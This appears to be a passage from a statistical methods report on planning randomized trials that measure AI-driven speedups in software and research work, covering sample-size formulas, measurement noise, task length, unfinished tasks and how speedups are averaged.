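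In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same programming task, and 48 of them used AI. Software recorded how long they spent in the code editor and related tools. After adjusting for experience, the estimated time saving was 21%, a speedup of 1.27x, with an interval from 0.97x to 1.67x. The trial's detectable ratio was about 1.47x.

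Giving everyone the same task removes differences between tasks but not between people. Log times in the Google trial had a standard deviation of 0.69, so for two randomly chosen engineers, there is an even chance that one takes at least 1.9 times as long as the other. This is more variation than remained in METR's trial (0.62), where every task was different but each came with a forecast. Adjusting the Google times for seniority and daily coding hours removed less than a tenth of the variance. Someone's own forecast for a task seems to be much more informative than their job level.

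The trial by Paradis and colleagues had only about 40% power to detect a speedup of 1.27x, its own estimate. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one Peng and colleagues had reported, and for an effect of that size Paradis and colleagues were right to consider their trial large enough to test the main effect. In a trial this size, it is unsurprising that the result was significant in a simple comparison but not after adjustment.

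*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that every later study covering a broader population found a smaller effect than Peng and colleagues did. Paradis and colleagues suggest that the two results differ mainly because freelancers are more varied than Google engineers. Chance may also have contributed, because 1.27x is right at the lower end of the earlier trial's interval.

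Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed much larger field trials of Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. They counted pull requests (finished pieces of code that a developer submits for review) instead of measuring task times, so the multiples below are for output per week.

| Trial | What researchers assigned at random | Sample | Outcome | Estimate and 95% interval | Detectable ratio against 1x |
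|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks | 246 tasks by 16 developers | Time on varied real tasks | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) | 1.25x |
| Peng and colleagues | People | 70 who finished, out of 95 | Time on one task | 2.26x (1.27x to 9.1x) | 1.9x |
| Paradis and colleagues | People | 96 engineers | Time on one task | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.67x) | 1.47x |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | People and teams | 1,746 developers | Weekly pull requests | 1.27x (1.02x to 1.53x) | 1.36x |
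| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | People | 320 developers | Weekly pull requests | 1.18x (0.81x to 1.55x) | 1.52x |
| Cui and colleagues, manufacturer | Teams | 3,054 developers | Weekly pull requests | 1.54x (0.70x to 2.38x) | 2.2x |

The detectable ratios in the last three rows come from multiplying each standard error by 2.8. Combining the three companies gives an estimate of 1.26x, with an interval from 1.06x to 1.46x and a detectable ratio of 1.29x. This estimate from nearly 5,000 developers is therefore slightly less precise than METR's estimate from 16, although the two measure different outcomes.

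### Why thousands of developers can give a wide interval

Pull requests are a noisy measure. In 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture, a developer submitted none. Before the trial, developers in Microsoft's comparison group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. At Accenture the average was 0.13 and the standard deviation was 0.47. Some of this variation comes from people's roles, since senior managers write little code. The analysis compares each developer with their own earlier output, which removes these stable differences but leaves the variation from week to week.

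Many people with access to Copilot also didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminders several months later. If 42.5% of a group uses a tool that raises output by 26%, the group's average output rises by 11%. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the share of people who use the tool, but this multiplies the standard error by 2.4. The trial then needs about 5.5 times as many developers as it would if everyone used the tool.

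Microsoft assigned 1,130 developers to groups by team, with about six people per team. Teammates work on the same projects and have busy and quiet weeks together, so six of them provide less information than six unrelated people. The comparisons were also short. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot, and everyone at the manufacturer had access after six weeks. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

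Cui and colleagues also report estimates with much smaller standard errors, which compare how developers' output changed after they started using Copilot with how it changed among developers who had not started. At Microsoft, this method gives an increase of 7.6% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the randomized estimate is 27.4% with a standard error of 12.9 points. At Accenture, it gives 52.7%, while the randomized estimate is 17.9%. The method is more precise because it also uses differences in when developers chose to start, but those developers' output may have been about to change anyway. The standard errors of the randomized estimates are therefore a better basis for planning a trial.

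### Estimating σ for a new trial

METR's σ of 0.62 is a reasonable starting value for programming tasks that take about two hours and have forecasts, but σ may be higher for other groups of people. The published interval for the new recruits in METR's late-2025 trial implies a standard error of 0.063, so σ was about 0.7 or higher if they did at least 500 of the trial's roughly 800 tasks.

A company can measure σ on its own work before it forbids anyone to use AI. Researchers forecast how long their next tasks will take, record the actual times, and fit the same regression without the AI term. The standard deviation of the regression's errors estimates σ. This estimate applies to work under the company's current rules on AI, and σ could differ for tasks where AI is forbidden or if AI helps much more on some tasks than on others.

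A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of σ. If 20 tasks produce an estimate of 0.62, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, so the main trial could need anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the planned number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the interval narrows to between 0.54 and 0.72. Participants only have to write down two numbers for each task they would do anyway, so most companies considering a trial should be able to include 100 tasks in the pilot.

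## Calculating how many tasks are needed

With a value for σ, planners can calculate how many tasks a trial needs. A trial that splits N tasks evenly between the two groups has a standard error of 2σ/√N. For 80% power and a two-sided false alarm rate of 5%, the true speedup must be 2.8 standard errors from the null hypothesis on the log scale. Combining these two facts and solving for N gives

N = 4σ² × (zα + zp)² / (ln R)²

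- N is the total number of tasks, half AI-allowed and half AI-forbidden.
- σ is the residual spread. The 4 in front of it is there because each group has only half of the tasks and the comparison contains the chance error of both groups.
- zα is the cutoff for a finding, in standard errors. It is 1.96 for a two-sided α of 5%.
- zp is how far beyond that cutoff the true value must lie. If the true value were exactly at the cutoff, half of all trials would miss it. For 80% power, zp is 0.84.
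- R is the true speedup divided by the speedup under the null hypothesis, and ln R is its natural logarithm.

Suppose σ is 0.62, the value from METR's early-2025 trial, and the researchers want to detect a speedup of 1.5x against a null hypothesis of 1x. Then 4σ² is 1.54, the square of 2.80 is 7.85, and their product is 12.07. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and its square is 0.164. Dividing the product by this square gives 73.4, so the trial needs 74 tasks.

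The formula is standard in medical statistics. O’Keeffe, Ambler and Barber (2017), in *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians*, give it for outcomes with a long upper tail, such as tumour size or the time something takes. Their version counts the patients in one group and lets each group have its own spread:

n = (σ₁² + σ₂²) × (zα + zp)² / (ln m₁ − ln m₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the median outcomes in the two groups. Setting the spreads equal and doubling n gives the formula above. The paper also shows how to calculate σ from the median and standard deviation in ordinary units. For example, if tasks have a median of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 1.66 hours, σ is 0.62 before any adjustment for forecasts.

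Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommends memorizing a shortcut for mental arithmetic. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of tasks needed in each group is 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. With σ = 0.62, the two groups together need 12.3/(ln R)² tasks, or about 75 for a 1.5x speedup.

### Task counts against no speedup

The table uses the same σ and error rates, and the null hypothesis is that AI makes no difference. All counts in this section are rounded up so that the groups are equal in size.

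| True speedup | ln R | Tasks from the formula | Power with that many tasks | Tasks that really give 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.095 | 1,330 | 80% | 1,332 |
| 1.2x | 0.182 | 364 | 80% | 366 |
| 1.5x | 0.405 | 74 | 79% | 76 |
| 2x | 0.693 | 26 | 78% | 28 |
| 3x | 1.099 | 10 | 69% | 14 |

The task counts in this section hold only if AI speeds up every task by the same factor and the tasks are independent, meaning that one task running late doesn't change the chance that another will. If the true speedup differs between people or tasks, a trial usually needs more data to support a claim about people and tasks outside the trial.

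For METR's 246 tasks, the formula gives a detectable ratio of 1.25x, which matches the ratio from METR's published interval. METR paid its developers about $300 per task. At that rate, detecting a 1.5x speedup would cost about $22,000 in participants' time, and detecting a 1.1x speedup about $400,000.

### Why the smallest trials need a few more tasks

The formula treats σ as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the trial's own tasks, and ten tasks give a poor estimate. The t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, allows for this by raising the cutoff for significance. With ten tasks, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.31 standard errors, and the power to detect a 3x speedup falls from 80% to about 69%.

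Lehr gives similar figures for his shortcut. The true power is 72% when it recommends 6 people per group, 76% when it recommends 10, and 78% when it recommends 16. The shortfall almost disappears above 20. O'Keeffe and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials for each of a range of sample sizes and found the same pattern. They suggest adding one or two people to each group in small trials. In the table above, one extra task per group is enough for every speedup except 3x, which needs two.

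Coin flips can also split the tasks unevenly in a very small trial. Ten fair flips produce an even split only 25% of the time, and 11% of the time they leave one group with two tasks or fewer. A split of eight and two is only as precise as an even split of about six tasks. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the task list and allowing AI on exactly half of it.

Even with the correction, 14 tasks are enough only to show that AI helps. If such a trial gave an estimate of 3x, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5x to 6.2x, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the true speedup was above 2x.

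The counts also depend on analysing the logarithms of the times. In one of the simulations by O’Keeffe and colleagues, the medians differed by a ratio of 1.5 and each group had 14 people. A t-test on the logarithms had 78% power, while a t-test on the original values had 69%. A larger sample didn't close the gap. For a ratio of 1.1, with 303 people per group, the figures were 80% and 64%. (In these simulations, both groups had the same standard deviation in the original units. When the standard deviations differed, the test on the original values sometimes had more power, because it compares means, which can differ even if the medians are equal.)

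Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) give an example of this in *Analyzing lognormal data*. They drew two small samples from distributions whose typical values differed by a factor of four. A t-test on the original values found no significant difference (p = 0.22). Analyzing the logarithms of the same data gave a p-value of 0.015 and an estimated ratio of 2.9, with an interval from 1.24 to 6.93.

### Whether small speedups are harder to confirm

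When the null hypothesis is a speedup of 1x, a trial needs far more tasks to detect a small speedup than a large one. The number of tasks is proportional to the inverse square of ln R, where R is the speedup, so halving ln R quadruples the number of tasks. Detecting a 1.1x speedup takes 18 times as many tasks as detecting a 1.5x speedup, and detecting a 1.05x speedup takes about 5,070 tasks.

But when the null hypothesis is a speedup, such as 2x, only the ratio between the two speedups matters, so telling 3x from 2x takes the same 74 tasks as telling 1.5x from 1x. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on the design of medical trials, states more generally that the sample size formula for continuous outcomes such as time is the same whether the interval has to exclude zero or some other stated value.

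| Speedups to tell apart | Ratio | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1x and 1.5x | 1.50 | 74 |
| 1.5x and 2x | 1.33 | 146 |
| 2x and 2.5x | 1.25 | 244 |
| 2.5x and 3x | 1.20 | 364 |
| 2x and 3x | 1.50 | 74 |

When the gap between two speedups is fixed, telling them apart takes more tasks the larger they are, as the first four rows show for a gap of 0.5x. If a policy has unevenly spaced thresholds at 1.5x, 2x and 3x, the hardest neighbouring pair to tell apart is 1.5x and 2x, which takes twice as many tasks as telling 2x from 3x.

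An estimate "within 0.25x", meaning a 95% interval about 0.5x wide, also takes more tasks when the speedup is larger. *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a set of notes from Chalmers, a Swedish university, gives the number of observations needed for an interval of a chosen length. On the log scale, an interval 0.5x wide has a length of about 0.5 if the estimate is 1x, but only about 0.17 if the estimate is 3x. With σ of 0.62, this takes about 96 tasks at 1x, 215 at 1.5x, 380 at 2x and 850 at 3x.

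Few decisions require that much precision at the top of the range. Going from a 3x to a 3.25x speedup shortens task time by only 8%, which would rarely matter to a company deciding whether to act. Planners can avoid running the extra tasks by stating the margin as a ratio, such as "within 15%", which requires the same number of tasks at every speedup.

### True speedups just above the threshold

Suppose a policy has a threshold of 1.5x and the true speedup is 1.7x. R is then only 1.7/1.5 = 1.13, so confirming that the speedup is above the threshold takes about 770 tasks, more than ten times as many as it takes to show that a 1.5x speedup is above 1x.

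| True speedup | Ratio to 1.5x | Tasks to confirm that it is above 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.07 | 2,898 |
| 1.7x | 1.13 | 772 |
| 1.8x | 1.20 | 364 |
| 2x | 1.33 | 146 |
| 2.5x | 1.67 | 48 |
| 3x | 2.00 | 26 |

The number of tasks needed grows without limit as the true speedup approaches the threshold. A trial the size of METR's, with 246 tasks, would have 80% power to confirm that the speedup exceeds the threshold only if the true speedup were at least 1.87x.

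Planners therefore have to assume a value for the true speedup, and the number of tasks they need depends heavily on that value. Medical researchers face the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to such trials, notes that the required sample size falls considerably if planners assume the new treatment is a little better than the old one. This makes an optimistic assumption tempting when money is short.

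The planners of a 146-task trial assumed a true speedup of 2x. The trial can still fail to confirm that the speedup exceeds the 1.5x threshold, because that requires an estimate above 1.83x.

| If the true speedup is | Chance that the trial confirms a crossing |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 9% |
| 1.7x | 23% |
| 1.8x | 43% |
| 2x | 80% |
| 2.25x | 98% |

If the true speedup is 1.7x, more than three quarters of such trials would fail to confirm that it had passed the threshold.

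Environmental regulators have the same difficulty with pollution limits. An incinerator company may have to decide whether the cadmium in each container of ash exceeds a legal limit. If the true concentration is just above the limit, no affordable number of samples can reliably show that it is. In its guidance on planning data collection, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) calls the values just past the limit a "gray region", where the answer is "too close to call". Planners accept high error rates inside this region because they consider the consequences of mistakes there relatively minor, and they collect enough samples to make errors rare outside it.

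For a speedup threshold of 1.5x, planners might end the gray region at 2x, which takes 146 tasks, or at 1.8x, which takes 364. The choice depends on the smallest speedup above the threshold that would be dangerous to miss. For a company deciding whether to commission an outside review, delaying the review might do little harm if the speedup is 1.7x. If 1.7x were already dangerous, extending the gray region to 2x would be a bad choice, even though it takes fewer tasks.

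Testing against a lower threshold may then be cheaper than running a larger trial. If the researchers test whether the speedup is above 1.25x, they need only 128 tasks for 80% power if the true speedup is 1.7x. The drawback is that more warnings would come early. For example, a true speedup of 1.4x, which is still below 1.5x, would trigger a warning in 18% of trials.

Reversing the burden of proof moves the gray region to the other side of the threshold. EPA illustrates this with two versions of the same limit, one where officials presume that a site is clean and one where they presume that it is contaminated. If a company must show that its speedup is below 1.5x, true speedups just under the threshold require the most tasks. The company needs 74 tasks if its true speedup is 1x, 244 if it is 1.2x, and 2,536 if it is 1.4x. A company close to the threshold would usually fail to show that it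 is below it, and whether that is unfair or suitably cautious depends on the policy's purpose.

### What stricter error rates cost

EPA also advises against adopting 5% and 20% as error limits out of habit. It recommends starting with strict limits, working out their cost, and relaxing them if necessary until the risks and the cost balance. The table covers the first part of this process for a ratio of 1.5, which applies to both 1.5x against 1x and 3x against 2x.

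| Two-sided α | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 tasks | 82 | 102 |
| 5% | 74 | 100 | 122 |
| 1% | 110 | 140 | 168 |
| 0.5% | 126 | 158 | 186 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends an α of 0.005 for new claims, which raises the requirement from 74 tasks to about 125. The increase is 70% for every ratio, so confirming a true speedup of 1.7x against a 1.5x threshold would take about 1,310 tasks instead of 770. The earlier figure of 89% was for one-sided tests, which start from a lower number of tasks.

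The false alarm rate substantially affects the number of tasks needed, but the assumed speedup matters more. In the example with a 1.5x threshold, lowering the assumed speedup from 1.8x to 1.7x more than doubles the number of tasks. Two groups could still spend months debating the false alarm rate while barely discussing this assumption.

One-sided tests need fewer tasks than two-sided tests. For a 2x speedup against a 1.5x threshold, the number of tasks falls from 146 with a two-sided α of 5% to 116 with a one-sided α of 5%. The first row of the table gives the one-sided counts. Planners should say which test they mean, because "5% α and 80% power" can describe either.

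### Uneven groups and unequal spreads

An even split takes the fewest tasks, but a moderately uneven one takes only slightly more. If a fraction f of the tasks is AI-allowed, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/(f × (1 − f)). Allowing AI on two thirds of the tasks raises the requirement by 12.5%, from 74 tasks to 84. Allowing it on three quarters raises the requirement by a third, to 100. Participants who dislike working without AI might prefer an uneven split, because even with the extra tasks they would do only 28 or 25 without AI, compared with 37.

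The spread may also be larger for AI-allowed tasks, since AI might finish some almost immediately and waste hours on others. If σ were 0.8 for those tasks and 0.62 for the rest, the version of the formula with separate spreads would give 98 tasks instead of 74. For the analysis, Motulsky and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test on the logarithms, which doesn't require equal spreads.

### Comparing speedups between kinds of work

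Researchers often want to know whether AI helps more with one kind of work than another, such as writing code than designing experiments. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that such comparisons take about four times as many tasks as the main result. The researchers have to estimate two speedups, each from half of the tasks, so each has a standard error √2 times that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one from the other on the log scale multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the overall estimate, and halving it takes four times as many tasks.

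If AI gives a 3x speedup on code and a 2x speedup on experiment design, a trial needs 296 tasks, half of each kind, for 80% power to detect the difference. With 74 tasks, the power would be about 29%. A trial of that size could easily show an overall speedup but no significant difference between the two kinds of work, even though the true speedup is 1.5 times as large for code.

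## Choosing the length of the tasks

The 74 tasks needed to distinguish a 1.5x speedup from no speedup could be two-hour bug fixes or month-long research projects. Short tasks take little time, so one person can finish many of them. But AI research also includes projects that last for weeks, and a company that wants to know whether its research has sped up needs to know whether those projects have sped up too.

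Task length largely determines how many hours of work the trial requires, although it does not appear in the sample size formula. If tasks take an average of L hours without AI and the true speedup is 1.5x, the 37 AI-forbidden tasks take 37L hours and the 37 AI-allowed tasks take 37L/1.5 hours.

| Average length without AI | Participant hours for 74 tasks | Cost at $150 an hour | Hours for each of 16 people |
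|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 123 | $18,500 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 493 | $74,000 | 31 |
| 40 hours | 2,470 | $370,000 | 154 |
| 160 hours | 9,870 | $1.5 million | 617 |

(The first row is below the earlier figure of $22,000 because AI shortens half of the tasks.)

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts at tasks lasting from a second to many hours. This took 2,529 hours, about as many as a single trial with 40-hour tasks. A co-author wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the timing had cost over $150,000, and that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

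Long tasks take even more calendar time than these hours suggest, because people spend much of their week on other things. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) discusses detailed time records from 45 software projects. Nichols, who collected the data, considered 14 hours of direct work on tasks a good week and 20 hours the best that teams achieved. At those rates, 617 hours would take 31 to 44 weeks. In its lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) warns that rigorous long-term studies do not fit the release schedules of AI companies. It considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, a bigger obstacle than cost.

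### Whether long tasks are more predictable

The table assumes σ is 0.62 at every task length, but that value comes from tasks of about two hours. Whether it holds for longer tasks depends on why they run late.

Suppose a 40-hour task consists of 20 two-hour pieces, and each piece runs long or short independently of the others. The long and short pieces then partly cancel out. With k pieces, the total time is k times as long but its standard deviation is only √k times as large, so the relative variation shrinks by a factor of √k. For 20 pieces, σ falls from 0.62 to about 0.15. The formula then gives 4.4 tasks, or about 147 hours of work, compared with 122 hours for two-hour tasks, so each hour provides nearly as much information as it does with two-hour tasks. In practice, the trial would need eight tasks, because researchers can't estimate σ well from four or five.

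If the participant misunderstands the goal or chooses a bad approach, and every piece takes twice as long, the variation doesn't average out across pieces, and σ stays at 0.62 however long the task is. Unfamiliar code can have the same effect. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems. A forecast can account for some of this, but only if the forecaster knows how unfamiliar the work will be.

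Real projects probably have both kinds of error. If a share s of the variance is common to the whole task, then roughly

σ² for the long task = σ² for one piece × (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Errors within a task | Length without AI | σ | Tasks needed | Participant hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 40 hours | 0.15 | 8 | 270 | $40,000 |
| Half shared | 40 hours | 0.45 | 40 | 1,330 | $200,000 |
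| All shared | 40 hours | 0.62 | 74 | 2,470 | $370,000 |
| All independent | 160 hours | 0.08 | 6 | 800 | $120,000 |
| Half shared | 160 hours | 0.44 | 38 | 5,070 | $760,000 |
| All shared | 160 hours | 0.62 | 74 | 9,870 | $1.5 million |

Longer tasks do not reduce the shared part of the variance, so the trial needs a minimum number of tasks however long they are. When half of the variance is shared, making each task four times as long, from 40 to 160 hours, reduces the number of tasks needed by only two.

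### What software records show

The best evidence on the spread of long tasks comes from SiP, a British software company. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analysed about 10,000 tasks that 22 developers had estimated between 2004 and 2014. Tasks estimated at 1 hour took an arithmetic mean of 1.36 hours and a geometric mean of 1.1 hours. (The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back to hours.) For tasks estimated at 100 hours, the arithmetic mean was 63 hours and the geometric mean was 38 hours.

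A wide gap between the two means indicates a large spread in the times. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, σ is the square root of twice the logarithm of the ratio of the means. This gives about 0.65 for the 1-hour tasks and 1.0 for the 100-hour tasks, so the spread was larger for the longer tasks. With σ at 1.0, a trial would need about 190 tasks to detect a 1.5x speedup, which would cost roughly $2.4 million at 100 hours per task.

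The value of 1.0 is uncertain, because probably few tasks had an estimate of exactly 100 hours. The company also sometimes gave large requests a rough placeholder estimate, and clients occasionally approved the work without further analysis. A trial with careful forecasts might do better. Jones and Cullum confirm that the distribution of actual times changes with the size of the estimate, but they consider any explanation a "just-so story" unless there is more detail about the work.

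Jones and Nichols's data are weak evidence that some errors cancel when tasks are added together. Individual tasks with twice the estimate tended to take 1.8 times as long. When they added up the tasks in each work package, the figure was 1.92. Random errors in estimates flatten this relationship, so the steeper one for packages suggests that adding tasks together removed some of the error. But packages may vary more in size than single tasks, which would also make the relationship steeper.

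On balance, planners should not count on σ falling much for long tasks. A company with records of estimated and actual hours on past projects can check this before it pays for a trial.

### The two-hour cap and splitting projects

METR avoided most of these problems by keeping tasks short. Becker and colleagues asked each developer for at least ten tasks and 20 to 40 hours of work in total. In their written instructions, they limited each task to four hours and described two hours or less as ideal. A single 40-hour task would have taken up all of a developer's time, so no developer could have worked both with and without AI.

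The cap changed which work the trial covered. One developer described the tasks as the usual ones but "sampled from the small end". In AI research, the cap could leave out most of the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system, gives a rough idea of how much. For the report, participants estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI.

| Estimated time without AI | Share of tasks |
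|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | 16.5% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 23.1% |
| More than 8 hours | 27.3% |
| Infeasible without AI | 33.2% |

Only about one task in six would have met a two-hour limit, and those tasks would make up an even smaller share of the hours. People may exaggerate how long work would take without AI, so the true share of tasks within the limit could be higher. The last row is a problem for any trial that measures time, because a task that nobody could finish without AI has no speedup multiple.

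Splitting a long project into short tasks lets the trial include some of the work that would otherwise be excluded. If researchers randomly allow or forbid AI on each task, splitting also gives a more precise estimate of the speedup. A bad project plan lengthens both kinds of task, so including a separate constant for each project in the regression removes most of the error they share.

Pieces of the same project affect each other, however. If AI writes a clean set of functions in the first piece, the second goes faster even though AI is forbidden there, and the trial underestimates the speedup. Participants also have to split the project before the coin flips, so they have already decided how to approach it. The result therefore omits any time AI would have saved by suggesting a simpler plan. Flipping one coin for the whole project avoids both problems but loses the statistical advantage.

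### Tasks that nobody finishes in time

The longer the tasks, the more of them will be unfinished when the trial ends. Even with METR's short tasks, developers did not finish seven AI-forbidden and six AI-allowed tasks that they had committed to. They deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that turned out to be too hard. The slowdown was 21% among developers who completed everything they had committed to, close to the main result of 19%, so the missing tasks probably had little effect on the estimate.

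In a trial of long tasks, leaving out unfinished work could seriously bias the result. Suppose tasks have a median of 40 hours without AI, the true speedup is 1.5x, σ is 0.62, and participants must stop after 60 hours on any task. About 26% of AI-forbidden tasks and 10% of AI-allowed tasks would be unfinished. If the researchers analysed only the finished tasks, they would estimate a speedup of 1.29x, because they would drop more slow tasks from the AI-forbidden group than from the AI-allowed group. Recording every unfinished task as taking 60 hours would give 1.40x, which is still too low.

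Survival analysis solves this problem. It comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, so researchers know only that those patients survived for at least a certain time. Similarly, if someone has spent 60 hours on a task without finishing it, the task takes them more than 60 hours.

The regression can stay the same as before. The software looks for the coefficients and the value of σ that make the data most likely. A finished task contributes the probability density of its actual log time. An unfinished task with a predicted log time of m that stopped after c hours contributes the probability of taking longer than c:

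1 − Φ((log c − m)/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The speedup multiple still comes from the coefficient for AI, and in the example the estimate would be centred close to 1.5x. Cox regression, which is more common in medicine, estimates how much more likely a task is to finish at any given moment, which is not a speedup multiple.

This method requires participants to record their hours on unfinished tasks. It also assumes that their reason for stopping is unrelated to how much work remained. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption, but giving up because a task is too hard violates it. Survival analysis also cannot correct a comparison if people refuse to do one kind of task. In METR's late-2025 trial, one developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

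### Fixing the time and scoring the work

Researchers can avoid unfinished tasks by giving everyone the same amount of time and scoring what they produce. For example, RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from METR, gives participants eight hours to get the highest score they can. This design makes a trial's cost predictable, and participants who run AI agents in the background don't have to work out which minutes to count.

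Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare how people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI score on AI research tasks. They warn that the result depends on the choice of tasks, because long, ambiguous problems favour people working with AI, while well-defined work that can run in parallel favours AI alone.

Scores are harder to compare with a speedup threshold. Suppose people average 60 points after eight hours without AI and 65 points with it, an increase of 8%. The speedup depends on how long people without AI would need to reach 65:

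- If their score rises steadily by 7.5 points an hour, they need 8.7 hours, so the speedup is 1.08x.
- If progress slows down and they need 16 hours, the speedup is 2x.
- If they get stuck at 62 points however long they work, no speedup multiple describes the difference.

To convert scores into a speedup, researchers therefore need to know how scores without AI change over time. They could let the AI-forbidden group continue for 16 or 24 hours and score the work at several points, but this gives up some of the savings. When progress is slow, small errors in the score become large errors in the speedup. In the 2x example, each doubling of time adds 5 points. If the difference in scores has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the speedup runs from 1.16x to 3.4x, even if the researchers know the curve exactly.

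A tight time limit may also change how much AI helps. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, with a cutoff for each stage. They found AI useful for reviewing literature and carrying out plans, but had difficulty checking and combining its output before the deadline. All the teams used AI, so we can't tell whether they would have done better without it. But their experience suggests that a short limit can make checking AI's work seem like a bigger burden than it would otherwise be, or reward people for skipping the checks.

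### Estimating the time without AI

Researchers can study long tasks more cheaply by paying only for the AI-allowed attempts. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take an engineer 80 hours to write without AI. Researchers would estimate the time without AI, then time someone doing the task with the latest AI. If the AI-allowed attempts averaged an hour, 50 of them would cost about $10,000.

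The savings are large, but any error in the estimates becomes an error in the measured speedup. SiP's records end in 2014, long before modern AI coding tools, and tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 on average. Comparing the estimates with the actual times would therefore have shown a speedup of about 1.6x without any AI. The post acknowledges that people are bad at such estimates and suggests using tasks that researchers have already timed, though it expects the existing ones to become outdated soon. The method might be good enough to recognise a 10x speedup, but it is a poor way to tell 2x from 1.5x.

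### What short tasks cannot show

Even a precise estimate of the speedup on two-hour tasks could overstate or understate the speedup on a month-long project. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models released between 2019 and 2025 succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, which suggests that AI might help less with long projects. But the length of task that the best models could complete half of the time was doubling about every seven months, so any such limit would soon shift to longer tasks.

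METR's late-2025 data are weak evidence for the opposite. TFD estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. Developers must have expected tasks in the first group to take more than an hour without AI, but TFD selected these tasks by expected saving, not by length, and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation.

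Long projects also include work that isn't part of any single short task, such as making the pieces fit together. If AI speeds up each of 20 two-hour pieces by 1.5x, the total falls from 40 hours to about 27. If the pieces then need 10 extra hours of repairs because they don't fit together, the project takes about 37 hours and the speedup is only 1.09x. AI could also help more with the whole than with the parts, for example by revealing early that an approach will fail.

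Letting the effect of AI vary with task length in the regression doesn't make it safe to extrapolate to longer tasks. In a trial like METR's early-2025 one, the forecast task lengths span such a narrow range that an extrapolated speedup of 1.5x for 40-hour tasks would have a 95% interval from about 0.7x to 3.3x. For the same speedup on 160-hour tasks, the interval would run from about 0.5x to 4.7x. Both intervals assume that the trend continues in a straight line on the log scale, which nobody can check without testing longer tasks.

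A trial meant to support a claim about long projects therefore has to include some. Twenty 40-hour tasks would cost about $100,000 if the true speedup is 1.5x. With σ at 0.62, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a speedup of about 2.3x or more. If σ were 0.15, it could reliably detect a speedup of 1.2x.

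## Allowing for different speedups across people and tasks

The task counts so far assume that AI speeds up every task by the same factor. In practice, AI might write a set of tests in minutes but waste an afternoon on a subtle bug, and some people benefit from it more than others. Researchers then have to choose which average speedup to estimate, and they usually need more tasks and people to estimate it.

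### Three averages of the same speedups

Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI. With AI, one takes 50 minutes (a 1.2x speedup) and the other 15 minutes (4x).

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the multiples | (1.2 + 4)/2 | 2.6x |
| Geometric mean | √(1.2 × 4) | 2.19x |
| Speedup in total time | 120 minutes/65 minutes | 1.85x |

If the threshold is 2x, the company has crossed it under the first two averages but not under the third. A policy therefore needs to specify which average to use as well as the threshold.

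The speedup in total time measures how much sooner people finish a fixed list of work, which is probably what most readers of a policy have in mind. The mean of the multiples is a poor guide to this because one very large multiple can dominate it. If AI cut the second task to one minute, the mean would jump to 30.6x and the geometric mean to 8.5x. The total time with AI would fall only from 65 minutes to 51, raising the speedup in total time to 2.35x.

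METR's regression estimates the geometric mean, which matches the ratio of mean times only if the regression's errors are independent of AI access. That holds if AI speeds up every task by the same factor. If the speedups vary, the AI-allowed times usually spread out more, and the slowest of them pull up the mean. When log times follow a normal distribution in both groups, the correction is

total-time speedup = geometric mean × e^((σ² without AI − σ² with AI)/2)

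In the two-task example, the logarithms of the speedups have a standard deviation of 0.60. Suppose speedups vary this much across a whole trial, regardless of how long each task would have taken, and σ is 0.62 without AI. Then σ² rises from 0.38 without AI to 0.75 with it, and a geometric mean of 2.19x corresponds to a total-time speedup of about 1.83x.

The correction can also go the other way if AI helps most with the tasks that would have run longest. Times then become more uniform, and the total-time speedup is larger than the geometric mean speedup. Researchers can check for both possibilities by comparing the residual spread in the two groups.

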